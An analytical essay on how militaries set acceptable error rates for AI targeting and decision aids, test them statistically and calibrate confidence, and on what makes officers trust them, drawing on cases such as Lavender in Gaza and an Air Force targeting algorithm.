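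Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by how reliable the technology is. The objection is mostly fair, because the memo sets no error rate for any task, although it does order measures of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", and the last of these could include accuracy. The memo also applies the same attitude to risk to chatbots for three million staff and to software agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, even though a wrong target may kill a family and a chatbot's mistake in a travel form wastes a few minutes.

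Delay does cause harm, but to justify using a particular aid now, the department would have to show that waiting would do more harm than the aid's extra errors. Suppose analysts cause 20 false strikes a year, the present aid would cause 30, and another year of work would reduce that to 10. Using the aid now would mean ten extra false strikes in the first year. If one false strike is as bad as nine missed launchers, the aid would have to make up for those strikes by finding at least 90 launchers that the analysts would have missed, which may be realistic for some aids.

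Speed within a single attack also has drawbacks. The ICRC cites US Army guidance that treats "tactical patience", or slowing down before an attack, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. In the example of the second drone, waiting was the best choice unless the officer was already about 97% sure.

### What an AI developer says about reliability

A month and a half after the memo, the department was in an open dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement that trained troops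 show every day. Amodei compares autonomous weapons with people but gives an error rate for neither. He leaves room for using such weapons later, since he thinks they may eventually prove critical for defence, and he says the department declined Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

Amodei does not extend his refusal to decision aids. He lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses that Anthropic supports, again without saying how often Claude gets them wrong. One can defend the distinction by arguing that a person can catch an aid's mistakes, but if staff approve outputs without examining them, the model's unreliability matters nearly as much as it would in an autonomous weapon.

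The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary quoted in the title, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. Who decides how the armed forces use a product is a serious question, but it is separate from how often the product fails. Permission for "any lawful purpose" doesn't set an error limit either, because the law doesn't specify one.

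### When software finds many more targets

An error rate that people accept for a few targets can produce far more harm when there are thousands. Shereshevsky uses illustrative numbers to contrast a traditional process that might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year with software that could generate 50 a day. At that rate, the software would produce 18,250 targets a year. If 5% of targets are wrong in both cases, the traditional process produces 5 wrong targets a year and the software about 913. To keep the total at 5, the software could be wrong only once in 3,650 targets.

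The later targets on a longer list are probably worth less than the first ones. This weakens the defense that the software's correct targets have grown in proportion to its mistakes, with still 19 correct targets for each mistake. A force with room for 100 targets will choose senior commanders and rocket launchers, and one with room for 18,250 will also include junior fighters. Missing a junior fighter does less harm, so the threshold for a strike should rise. If it does a quarter as much harm as missing a launcher, and a false strike is as bad as before, the threshold rises from 90% to about 97%. A force that keeps the same error limit as its target list grows is therefore becoming less careful.

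Shereshevsky and Shany argue that a high volume of strikes is dangerous even when every target is lawful. The law of armed conflict does not oblige anyone to attack every lawful target, and armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and strike everything the law allows. Software weakens the last of these restraints, so forces can cause much more destruction without breaking any rule. Their suggested remedies include presuming a strike illegal if an aid helped select it and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed level, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

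He also calls the argument theoretical and leaves open whether a deeply hostile army would destroy much less without the software. Some evidence suggests finding targets was once a constraint. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote an Israeli colonel who said in 2023 that AI had for the first time let the army assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. Israel's official figures give 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, or about 430 a day, but do not show how many of these the army would have found without AI. Still, if the colonel was right, the supply of targets no longer limited the number of attacks, and a limit on errors would not have done so in its place.

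### The reported 10% error rate of Lavender

The best-known report of an army accepting a particular error rate also comes from the war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination (Abraham, 2024). His sources were Israeli intelligence officers with inside knowledge of the system.

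Lavender reportedly gives people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch believes Lavender uses positive unlabelled learning. Developers give the software data on people the army already suspects, and it searches the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. A book by the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit describes a similar tool, for which suspicious signs could include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones. Many civilians also change phones in a war, so such signs can easily produce false alarms. Officers reportedly set the minimum score at which the army may treat someone as a target.

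The 10% figure comes from a check on the people Lavender had marked. As Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise the reporting, intelligence staff examined samples from the list during the first two weeks of the war and stopped when a check found 90% accuracy. After that, staff reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person would need about 206 hours to review all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked.

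So 10% of the people Lavender marked seemed to be wrongly marked. If the sample was typical of the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were errors, though the army did not necessarily attack them. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so Lavender would have wrongly marked only about 0.16% of the people who did not belong on the list. The same result could therefore sound alarming or excellent, depending on which percentage an official quoted.

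The figure also does not count militants whom Lavender missed or relatives who died beside a correctly identified man. Checking someone's affiliation might not reveal that the army was following the wrong person. One of Abraham's sources, whom Common Dreams quotes as "B.", said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a random man. Human Rights Watch notes that Israeli authorities define terrorist groups broadly. If the training data used similar definitions, someone the army had no right to attack could count as correctly identified.

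The army disputes the account. In a reply that the AI Incident Database reproduces, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its tools only help analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. An army spokesman said an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target, according to Space War. The army also claimed that its tools "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", the NZ Herald reports.

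The denial about what the software does is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation described by Human Rights Watch. In it, the head of AI at the army's signals intelligence unit discussed a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. It is harder to establish how carefully analysts checked the targets. Both accounts could be partly true, since the army's rules could require a full check while some officers spent 20 seconds. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a similar analysis in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which suggests that the army intended Lavender as a store of intelligence but may have used it to validate targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the evidence points to a concern with speed more than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless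 the army opens its systems to them. Outsiders also cannot verify the army's claim of improved accuracy unless it publishes its analysts' error rates with and without the tools.

Even if the 90% is correct, it is an average, and each target must meet the threshold for a ratio of nine to one. If half of the marked men had a 98% probability of being militants and the other half 82%, the average would be 90%, but the army should have attacked nobody in the second half. Abraham also reported that the army tracked many of the men to their homes and bombed them there with their families. Counting the relatives makes the necessary probability much higher, and in many cases no degree of certainty about the man would be enough.

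### Whether people demand more of machines than of people

Leaders who set an error limit also have to consider whether the public and the officers who use an aid will tolerate its mistakes. In an experiment on a related question, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross asked participants whether to approve strikes and varied whether the information came from human intelligence officers or a decision aid. Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

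This suggests that people are warier of machines than of officers when many civilians could die, though they may be reacting partly to a lack of detail. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Participants approving a hypothetical strike also don't face the fatigue or pressure of a real headquarters.

The experiment measured willingness to approve a strike, not how much error people will accept. Someone may prefer an officer's information because they assume officers are more accurate, but still be willing to accept the same error rate from software. To separate assumptions about accuracy from tolerance for error, researchers could tell participants that officers and software are each wrong in 5% of cases and ask whether they would allow each to recommend targets. They could then lower the software's error rate until participants judged it as acceptable as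 the officers. If participants insisted on 1%, that would be evidence that they hold machines to a stricter standard. Running the study with both officers and civilians would show whether the people who use the aid accept more error than the public does.

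## Testing whether the aid meets the limit

Once leaders have set an error limit, testers must check whether the aid stays within it under the conditions officers will face. The developer's accuracy figure is not enough, because it usually comes from images much like those the model trained on.

### Defining the task and collecting new cases

Suppose a force wants to use the launcher aid on drone video of roads and woodland. Testers first write down the task, the conditions in which officers may use the aid (cameras, heights and weather), and the limits it must meet. Here, it may miss no more than 10% of launchers and wrongly flag no more than 1% of other vehicles. An alert that could justify a strike by itself would need the tighter limit of about 0.2% from the earlier example. Testers should fix all this before they see any results. Otherwise, somebody will be tempted to exclude footage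 on which the aid did badly, such as footage of snow.

They then need test cases that the developer has not used. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, requires an independent set of test cases that developers never receive and that shares no cases with the training data. The set should resemble real missions, mix familiar and new conditions, and allow for faulty inputs.

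A test set can share no cases with the training data and still be too easy. Two frames of the same truck, filmed a second apart, are different images, but a model trained on one will easily recognize the other. Testers should therefore keep every vehicle, place and flight in the test set out of the training data. They should also limit how often they tell the developer the score. A developer who gets a score after each of 50 attempts can keep whatever changes raised it, and will gradually fit the model to the test without seeing any test images.

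The test should use the version of the aid that soldiers will run. Developers sometimes compress a model to fit a smaller computer, such as one on a drone, and the manual tells testers to consider how this affects performance.

### Scoring each kind of error

Overall accuracy means little when targets are rare. On a road with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, software that never flags anything is 98% accurate. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar example of a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is imminent. The guidebook recommends also measuring *precision*, the share of alerts that are right, and *recall*, the share of real targets that the aid finds.

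Developers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, a single number that weights them equally. In the invented test of 200 vehicles, the aid had a precision of 76% and a recall of 95%, for an F1 score of 84%. The analysts had a precision of 84% and a recall of 80%, for an F1 score of 82%. The aid scored higher on F1, but it did clearly worse than the analysts when a false strike counted nine times as heavily as a miss. Testers should therefore report misses and false alarms separately, so that whoever set the limits can apply their own weights.

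### How many cases a test needs

If an aid makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. An aid with an error rate of *p* gets through *n* trials without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. For example, if the aid examines 300 harmless vehicles and raises no false alarms, testers can claim that its false alarm rate is below 1%, because an aid that wrongly flagged 1% of vehicles would get through all 300 only 4.9% of the time. To support a limit of 0.2%, they would need 1,500 harmless vehicles and no false alarms.

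Good aids will often fail a test that allows no false alarms. An aid that wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless vehicles, half the limit, has just a 22% chance of getting through 300 of them without a false alarm. A larger test is fairer. With 3,000 harmless vehicles, testers could allow up to 20 false alarms and still be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and the same aid would pass about 92% of the time.

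Testers also have to decide what counts as passing. One false alarm in 300 is a measured rate of 0.33%, well under the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. For an aid that helps to choose targets, the whole plausible range should lie below the limit, since civilians would suffer if the true rate were above it. For software that summarises supply reports, a measured rate below the limit is probably good enough.

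Comparing an aid with people, or with a rival aid, takes far more cases. To tell an error rate of 5% from one of 8%, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,060

The 7.85 reflects two risks that testers conventionally accept, a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. (Statisticians call the remaining 80% the test's power.) If the error being measured is a missed launcher, all 1,060 cases must be launchers. If one clip in five shows a launcher, the test needs 5,300 clips.

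By this standard the invented test was much too small. The aid missed two of 40 launchers, or 5%, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate from 0.6% to 17%. Real forces may struggle to run a larger test, since few can film 1,000 enemy launchers.

### Reporting by condition

An average can also conceal a condition in which testers know almost nothing. The table shows invented results for false alarms.

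| Condition | Harmless vehicles | False alarms | Measured rate | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Dust | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Snow | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| All | 860 | 7 | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The measured rate for all conditions together is under the 1% limit, but in dust it is twice the limit. The measured rate is lowest in snow, at 0%, but it is also the most uncertain, because 60 vehicles are too few to show that the true rate is below about 5%. An officer who saw only the 0% might trust the aid most in snow without knowing how uncertain that figure is.

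Combining conditions also increases the amount of testing needed. Four kinds of weather, three sensors, three types of terrain and vehicles with or without camouflage make 72 combinations, and testing 300 harmless vehicles in each would require 21,600 in total. Testers usually test some of the combinations and estimate the results for the rest, a method called design of experiments. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, continues to support the method as a way to learn the most from scarce resources.

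The guidebook expresses more doubt about using the method for machine learning. The method assumes that performance changes smoothly between the tested points, but many learned models can change their output sharply after a tiny change in the input. Engineers can use physics to predict that an aircraft's behaviour will change abruptly near the speed of sound, but they have no theory for predicting where such changes will occur in most learned models.

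The guidebook proposes testing average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can use a planned sample to measure the average, then search deliberately for failures, using each result to choose the next test. This division is sensible as long as they report the two sets of results separately, because failures found by a deliberate search show that a weakness exists but not how often it will occur on an ordinary road.

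### When cases are not independent

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 harmless vehicles are really 30 trucks, each filmed ten times. If the aid treats all ten clips of a truck alike, the testers have only 30 independent cases, and a test with no errors supports a claim that the error rate is under 10%, not under 1%.

Most tests fall between these extremes. The effective number of cases is *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*], where *n* is the total number of clips, *m* is the number of clips per truck, and *r* is the correlation between results for the same truck, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 10 clips per truck and *r* at 0.5, the 300 clips count as 300 / 5.5, or about 55 cases, and the test supports only a weaker claim of about 5.5%.

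Clips from the same flight, the same village or the same morning's light can be related, so testers learn more by filming new trucks in new places than by filming the same trucks again. The enemy can also make cases dependent. If a brigade covers all its launchers with the same type of camouflage net and the software can't recognize launchers under it, the aid may miss all of them, even if the test included many different launchers.

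### The Air Force algorithm that was confidently wrong

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in December 2021, reports that an experimental target recognition program became much less accurate when conditions changed. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was right only about 25% of the time when it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

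Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence than by its 25% accuracy. It still estimated that it was right 90% of the time, so it was "confidently wrong". The 90% was the program's own estimate, not an earlier test score. He blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data. If the 25% applied to its alerts, an officer who trusted the program's estimate and acted on 100 alerts would have expected about 10 to be wrong, but about 75 would have been.

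The story is one official's brief account, and the article does not give the number of images, the accuracy under the original conditions or the split between misses and false alarms. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result cannot show which change lowered the accuracy. To find out, testers would have to change one at a time. Simpson's 25% figure came from a test, but Military Times later described it as accuracy "in real conditions", which makes it sound like a combat result.

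A score from an old test can still be useful if only the mix of conditions changes. If labels are right 90% of the time in clear air and 40% in dust, testers can work out that accuracy will be 65% where half the footage is dusty. But they cannot make that calculation for a condition they never tested. The model may have failed on overhead footage because it had learned to recognise a missile by its side profile or long shadow, which are not much help from that angle. Its confidence comes from the same training, so it may not drop when those cues disappear.

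The obvious remedy is to collect more images, but as Defense One notes, Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians. Developers therefore increasingly make artificial images from real ones. These can fill gaps but may lack details that matter in real footage, or contain patterns absent from it. The guidebook advises testers to watch for differences between a model's performance on real and synthetic data.

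Sometimes the number of targets changes rather than their appearance. According to Brookings, US forces sent Patriot batteries to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, and let the system work largely by itself so that it could respond in time. Instead, friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. If the batteries had mistaken just one in 1,000 of the first month's 41,000 flights for a missile, they would have raised 41 false alerts, compared with at most nine real ones. A test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft would not have revealed this problem. The US Army later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, which leaves the decision to fire to a person.

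### What has changed in official testing

The written rules are now much better suited to a case like Simpson's. The December 2024 manual requires the withheld test cases to include examples from outside the training conditions, and calls for the set to grow over time. It suggests measuring how much the test cases differ from the training data and how closely they match the places where forces will operate. Testers who followed it would have had a good chance of catching the Air Force program's failure, although somebody would still have had to think of testing the overhead view.

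Fewer people now apply the rules. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to drop any function that was redundant or not required by statute and to cut its workforce, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The staff may be biased, since their office had just lost most of its posts, but GAO also noted gaps in expertise in key fields such as electronic warfare.

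DOT&E itself presents the changes as a way to work faster. In its annual report, it promises to overhaul the testing manuals and to reduce or even eliminate the separation between tests by contractors, government developers and operational testers. Reducing the separation makes sense because a fault costs much less to fix before the aid reaches troops. But developers may then get to know the cases used for the final verdict. A force can avoid this by sharing early test results freely while withholding one set of cases for the end.

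The department is also trying to speed up testing with new tools. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, describes a request for a test "harness" to which any company's model could connect. It would run attacks on the model, simulate failing networks and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the tests should be hard to game and have clear scoring criteria. A standing collection of such tests would help the department meet its goal of using new models within 30 days of release, since testers cannot film thousands of trucks in a month. But the March 2026 notice only asked companies for proposals, so it is not evidence that the department had such a system.

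In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian US agency, announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform's scores will be harder to inflate if developers cannot obtain that data. Armed forces would still need their own test cases, because a general score is weak evidence of how an aid performs on launchers under trees. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, also cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

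### Checking a confidence score

To check a confidence score, testers group the aid's outputs into bands by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each band with the share of outputs that were correct. The table shows invented results for 1,000 labels.

| Confidence band | Labels | Average confidence | Labels that were right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 300 | 60% | 225 | 75% | 15 points |
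| 70–89% | 400 | 80% | 320 | 80% | 0 points |
| 90–100% | 300 | 95% | 240 | 80% | 15 points |

Weighting each gap by the number of labels in its band gives the average gap:

(300 × 15 + 400 × 0 + 300 × 15) / 1,000 = 9 percentage points

Engineers call this the expected calibration error. The testers would have found nothing wrong if they had compared only the overall averages, because average confidence and actual accuracy are both 78.5%. The aid's confidence scores are too low for its low-confidence labels and too high for its high-confidence ones, and the two errors cancel out in the averages.

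They do not cancel out for an officer who acts only on labels above 90%. She would expect about 15 of the 300 labels in the top band to be wrong, but 60 are. Testers should therefore report both the average gap and the gap in the band where officers will act. They also need plenty of cases in that band. With 240 right out of 300, the true accuracy is probably between 75% and 84%, clearly below the stated 95%. With 24 right out of 30, it could be from about 61% to 92%.

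A small gap does not make a score useful. An aid that gave every label a confidence of 78.5% would have a gap of zero here, but its score would not help anyone tell right labels from wrong ones. In the table, labels in the middle and top bands are right equally often, so above 70% a higher score does not mean a label is more likely to be right.

Developers can correct such a score, for example by displaying 80% whenever the model produces 95%. The correction holds only for conditions like those in the test. If Simpson's team had corrected their program's confidence using oblique images, the corrected scores could still have been badly wrong for overhead images. Testers should therefore check each condition separately, as well as the whole set.

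### Assessing plans and text

Official guidance gives much less help with plans and text from language models. The Department of Defense's manual, as issued in 2024, does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, but is meant to once test procedures mature. The department's guidebook calls the testing of generative AI "still in its infancy". Forces already use language models, so testers have to combine several partial methods.

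The easiest test is to check each plan against known constraints, such as fuel, weapon range, the number of missiles available and areas that forces may not strike. Ordinary software can do this for every plan, even when a tool produces 300 for one problem. Such checks could have caught the plans in DASH 2 that used infrared sensors without allowing for cloud, but only if someone had written a rule about cloud. They can also miss plans that meet every constraint but are still unwise.

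Plans that pass can go to a panel of experts who don't know which came from software. Testers also need to check that the panel's judgments are reliable. If two assessors each approved 80% of the plans at random, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of them. Agreement on 75% is only 7 of the 32 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. Testers can also include a few plans with a known fatal flaw. If the assessors approve those, their approval of the other plans is little evidence that those plans are sound.

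Panels will do better on narrow tasks. Cropsey, an Air Force official, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that restricting AI to narrow uses lets operators keep a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like. An assessor who has refuelled aircraft for years can quickly spot a bad refuelling plan, but nobody has comparable experience of planning a whole war.

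Testers also need to run language models repeatedly on the same problem, because the models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer differently each time. A model that produces valid plans in 90% of its runs on 20 problems might fail occasionally on every problem, in which case comparing several runs could expose a faulty plan. Or it might always succeed on 18 problems and always fail on the other two, in which case comparing runs would reveal nothing. Testers can distinguish these two patterns by running each problem many times, with small changes in wording. They should not count the repeated runs as new test cases, since 50 runs on each of 20 problems still cover only 20 problems.

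Testers can count errors in summaries in something closer to the usual way. Experienced staff can read the source reports and list the facts that the commander must know, without having seen the software's summary. Listed facts missing from the summary count as misses, and statements that the reports do not support count as false alarms. With 40 sets of reports and five essential facts in each, testers would have 200 facts to check, although facts from the same set are not fully independent.

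The public military record offers little evidence on whether language models are less confident when they are wrong. The DASH experiments of 2025 produced rates of valid plans, but those rates do not show whether a tool was less confident in its bad plans than in its good ones. Pentagon contract guidance now calls for language models that prioritise factual accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Contractors may have to supply documentation, and they have 15 business days to respond to a notice about an output that may break the rules. These requirements give the department some leverage after a bad answer, but they do not measure how often bad answers occur.

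Testers could measure whether the aid says "I don't know" when it should by including questions that the briefing cannot answer and by scoring wrong answers below "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer also earns zero, an aid with 30% confidence in its answer should always guess. If a wrong answer loses nine points, that guess loses an average of six (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6), and the aid scores better by answering "I don't know" unless its confidence is above 90%.

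## What makes officers willing to trust an aid

Good test results give officers a reason to trust an aid, but some will distrust an aid that has passed every test or trust one that nobody has tested. Whether officers trust an aid also depends on their general attitude to machines, the situation, what they have seen the aid do and what other people tell them about it.

### Disposition, situation and experience

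Some people trust machines in general more readily than others do. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes a senior American officer who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Better test results would probably not change that officer's mind. Age is a poor guide to how readily someone trusts machines. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, think younger people probably trust new technology more, but warn against generational stereotypes. Lushenko cites research that found people born between 1997 and 2007 sceptical of AI.

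The same person may also trust an aid in one situation and not in another. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found in 2017 that soldiers who coordinate air strikes from the ground preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire, as Lushenko recounts in an article for the Modern War Institute. Drone operators contested the findings. Even if the findings are right, the soldiers may have thought drones were just as reliable under fire. An error near friendly troops is more serious, so a soldier can reasonably demand more certainty from the same machine.

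Officers also learn from using an aid. Balis and O'Neill observe that trust grows with familiarity as long as the experience is good, even when people don't understand the technology, as with mobile phones. Financial traders find out quickly and often whether their software was right, but armed forces fight rarely, and the effects of a decision may take a long time to appear. An officer's experience is therefore usually a small sample. If she has checked 20 launcher labels and all were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Exercises can supply more cases, and the former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall considers them key to operators' trust in uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

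### Trust taken second-hand

A commander who never uses the system herself has to rely on testers, superiors and staff. Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust, because her trust in a person carries over to the machine. In their example, parachute regiments lost confidence when the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes. The army helped restore it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute it had packed.

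One safe jump is very weak evidence about how often the parachutes fail, and even 100 would support only a claim that fewer than about 3% fail. The jump was persuasive because the supervisor knew the machine well, could not pick out a good parachute and would die if the parachute failed. The developer of a decision aid rarely takes a comparable risk, so a commander should ask what the developer knows about the aid's errors and whether someone else chose the test cases.

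Balis and O'Neill expect transitive trust to weaken as AI spreads, because fewer users will know the people who built it. A Pentagon task force on generative AI keeps some of that personal connection. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the task force builds tools alongside the units that will use them and relies on trained champions to spread them to other units. Soldiers may well trust a colleague more than a test report, but the colleague knows only how the tool performed in their own unit.

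Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it, and that leaders shape what their subordinates adopt. A commander who hears five staff officers praise an aid may therefore mistake one piece of evidence for five if they all got their opinion from the same general or the same test report.

An officer may not know that software helped produce a report. In spring 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it, according to *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* in The Western Journal, a conservative American outlet. The article attributes this account to the Department of War and quotes Justin Lynch, a defence analyst, who said that someone appeared to have used a chatbot to help produce the report. An officer who didn't know this would trust the chatbot's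 output as she normally trusts an analyst's. Staff can prevent this by marking which parts of a report came from software and who checked them.

### Lushenko's experiment with senior officers

Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, tested which features of an AI system make officers trust it. In October 2023 he surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military will draw its generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, and most were aged 36 to 55. He surveyed officers he could reach (a convenience sample), so they don't represent the whole US military.

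Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose attributes vary at random. Each officer read nine descriptions, which varied in nine attributes, of a large war in which US Army forces adopt "a new AI-enabled military technology" against an equally strong enemy. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25 and the neutral midpoint is 0.5.

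A computer chose the features at random, so descriptions with high precision had, on average, the same mix of other features as those with lower precision. The difference in average trust between the two groups therefore estimates the effect of precision alone. The table gives the main results.

| Attribute | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
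| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Soldiers saved | More instead of fewer | Higher; the average was 0.58 with the fewest saved |
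| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Other users | Countries such as China, France or Israel | No clear effect |

Average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.70 for maximum precision, a little less than half a step on the five-point scale. Most of that gain came between substantial precision, which averaged 0.62, and maximum. One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95% accurate when no human could be held accountable.

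Average trust was 0.68 when a person and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Full autonomy combined with strikes lowered trust by 0.12.

Civilian casualties affected trust almost three times as much as precision did, and the highest casualty level lowered average trust to 0.47, just below neutral. But the size of each effect depends on the range Lushenko chose. Casualties ranged from almost none into the hundreds or beyond, while precision ranged only from "moderate" to "maximum". If the least precise system had been wrong half the time, precision might have mattered much more.

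Average trust in Lushenko's data was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but his data are better evidence that officers want some outside oversight than that they want it to be international.

In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission. This is another reason for leaders to set error limits in advance, since operators may otherwise accept more mistakes than their commanders would.

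### What the ratings leave open

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to use force. But the descriptions in his survey concern a technology that soldiers use in war, for purposes such as strikes and relaying communications, and never mention advice to a commander. His article for the Modern War Institute presents the same survey as a study of machines on the battlefield. He argues that attitudes probably carry over between the battlefield and strategic levels, and suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. For now, the results are better evidence about sensors and weapons than about software that drafts plans.

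The officers also knew the outcome before they gave their rating, whereas a commander deciding whether to follow an aid doesn't know how many civilians will die. A low rating for a technology that killed many civilians may reflect disapproval of the result more than an expectation that the technology will fail.

Officers' ratings may also differ from their decisions. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. An officer who reports distrusting autonomous systems on a questionnaire might still approve every label at three in the morning, so researchers also need to observe how people respond to right and wrong advice. Finally, the technology was imaginary and had no actual error rate, so the survey cannot show whether anyone's trust was justified.

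### Whether human control still secures confidence

Armed forces have usually answered doubts about military AI by promising "meaningful human control". Balis and O'Neill argue that this promise is no longer enough. Before a commander decides, software may have chosen what information she sees without showing her what it left out. They question whether her decision to strike then involves more human judgement than one that a machine carries out itself. In missile and cyber defence, people are often too slow to check each action.

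Balis and O'Neill would instead build trust in the aid's purpose, data, processing and outputs, and in the organisation around it. They describe these kinds of trust as multiplying, so if any one is zero, the total is zero. The warning is sensible because good processing cannot make up for false data, but trust has no natural unit, so nobody should treat the multiplication as a literal calculation.

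The RUSI paper describes the organisation as the hardest part and arguably the most important. Commanders would have to understand AI well enough to challenge it as well as work with it. Armed forces would have to rethink training, careers and the size, location and make-up of headquarters, and let civilian specialists hold influential posts there. If a commander with this education read "launcher, confirmed" in a briefing, they would know to ask who confirmed it and how the aid performs in dust. A RAND report makes a related proposal. According to *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026), it proposes a series of certificates that would build AI skills over time and modernise officers' education. The RUSI paper builds on earlier work by QinetiQ, a defence technology company with a commercial interest in adoption, but the case for educating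 commanders is strong regardless.

The claim about confidence is less certain. In Lushenko's survey, officers trusted systems under shared control more than fully autonomous ones, so some human involvement still seems to reassure them.

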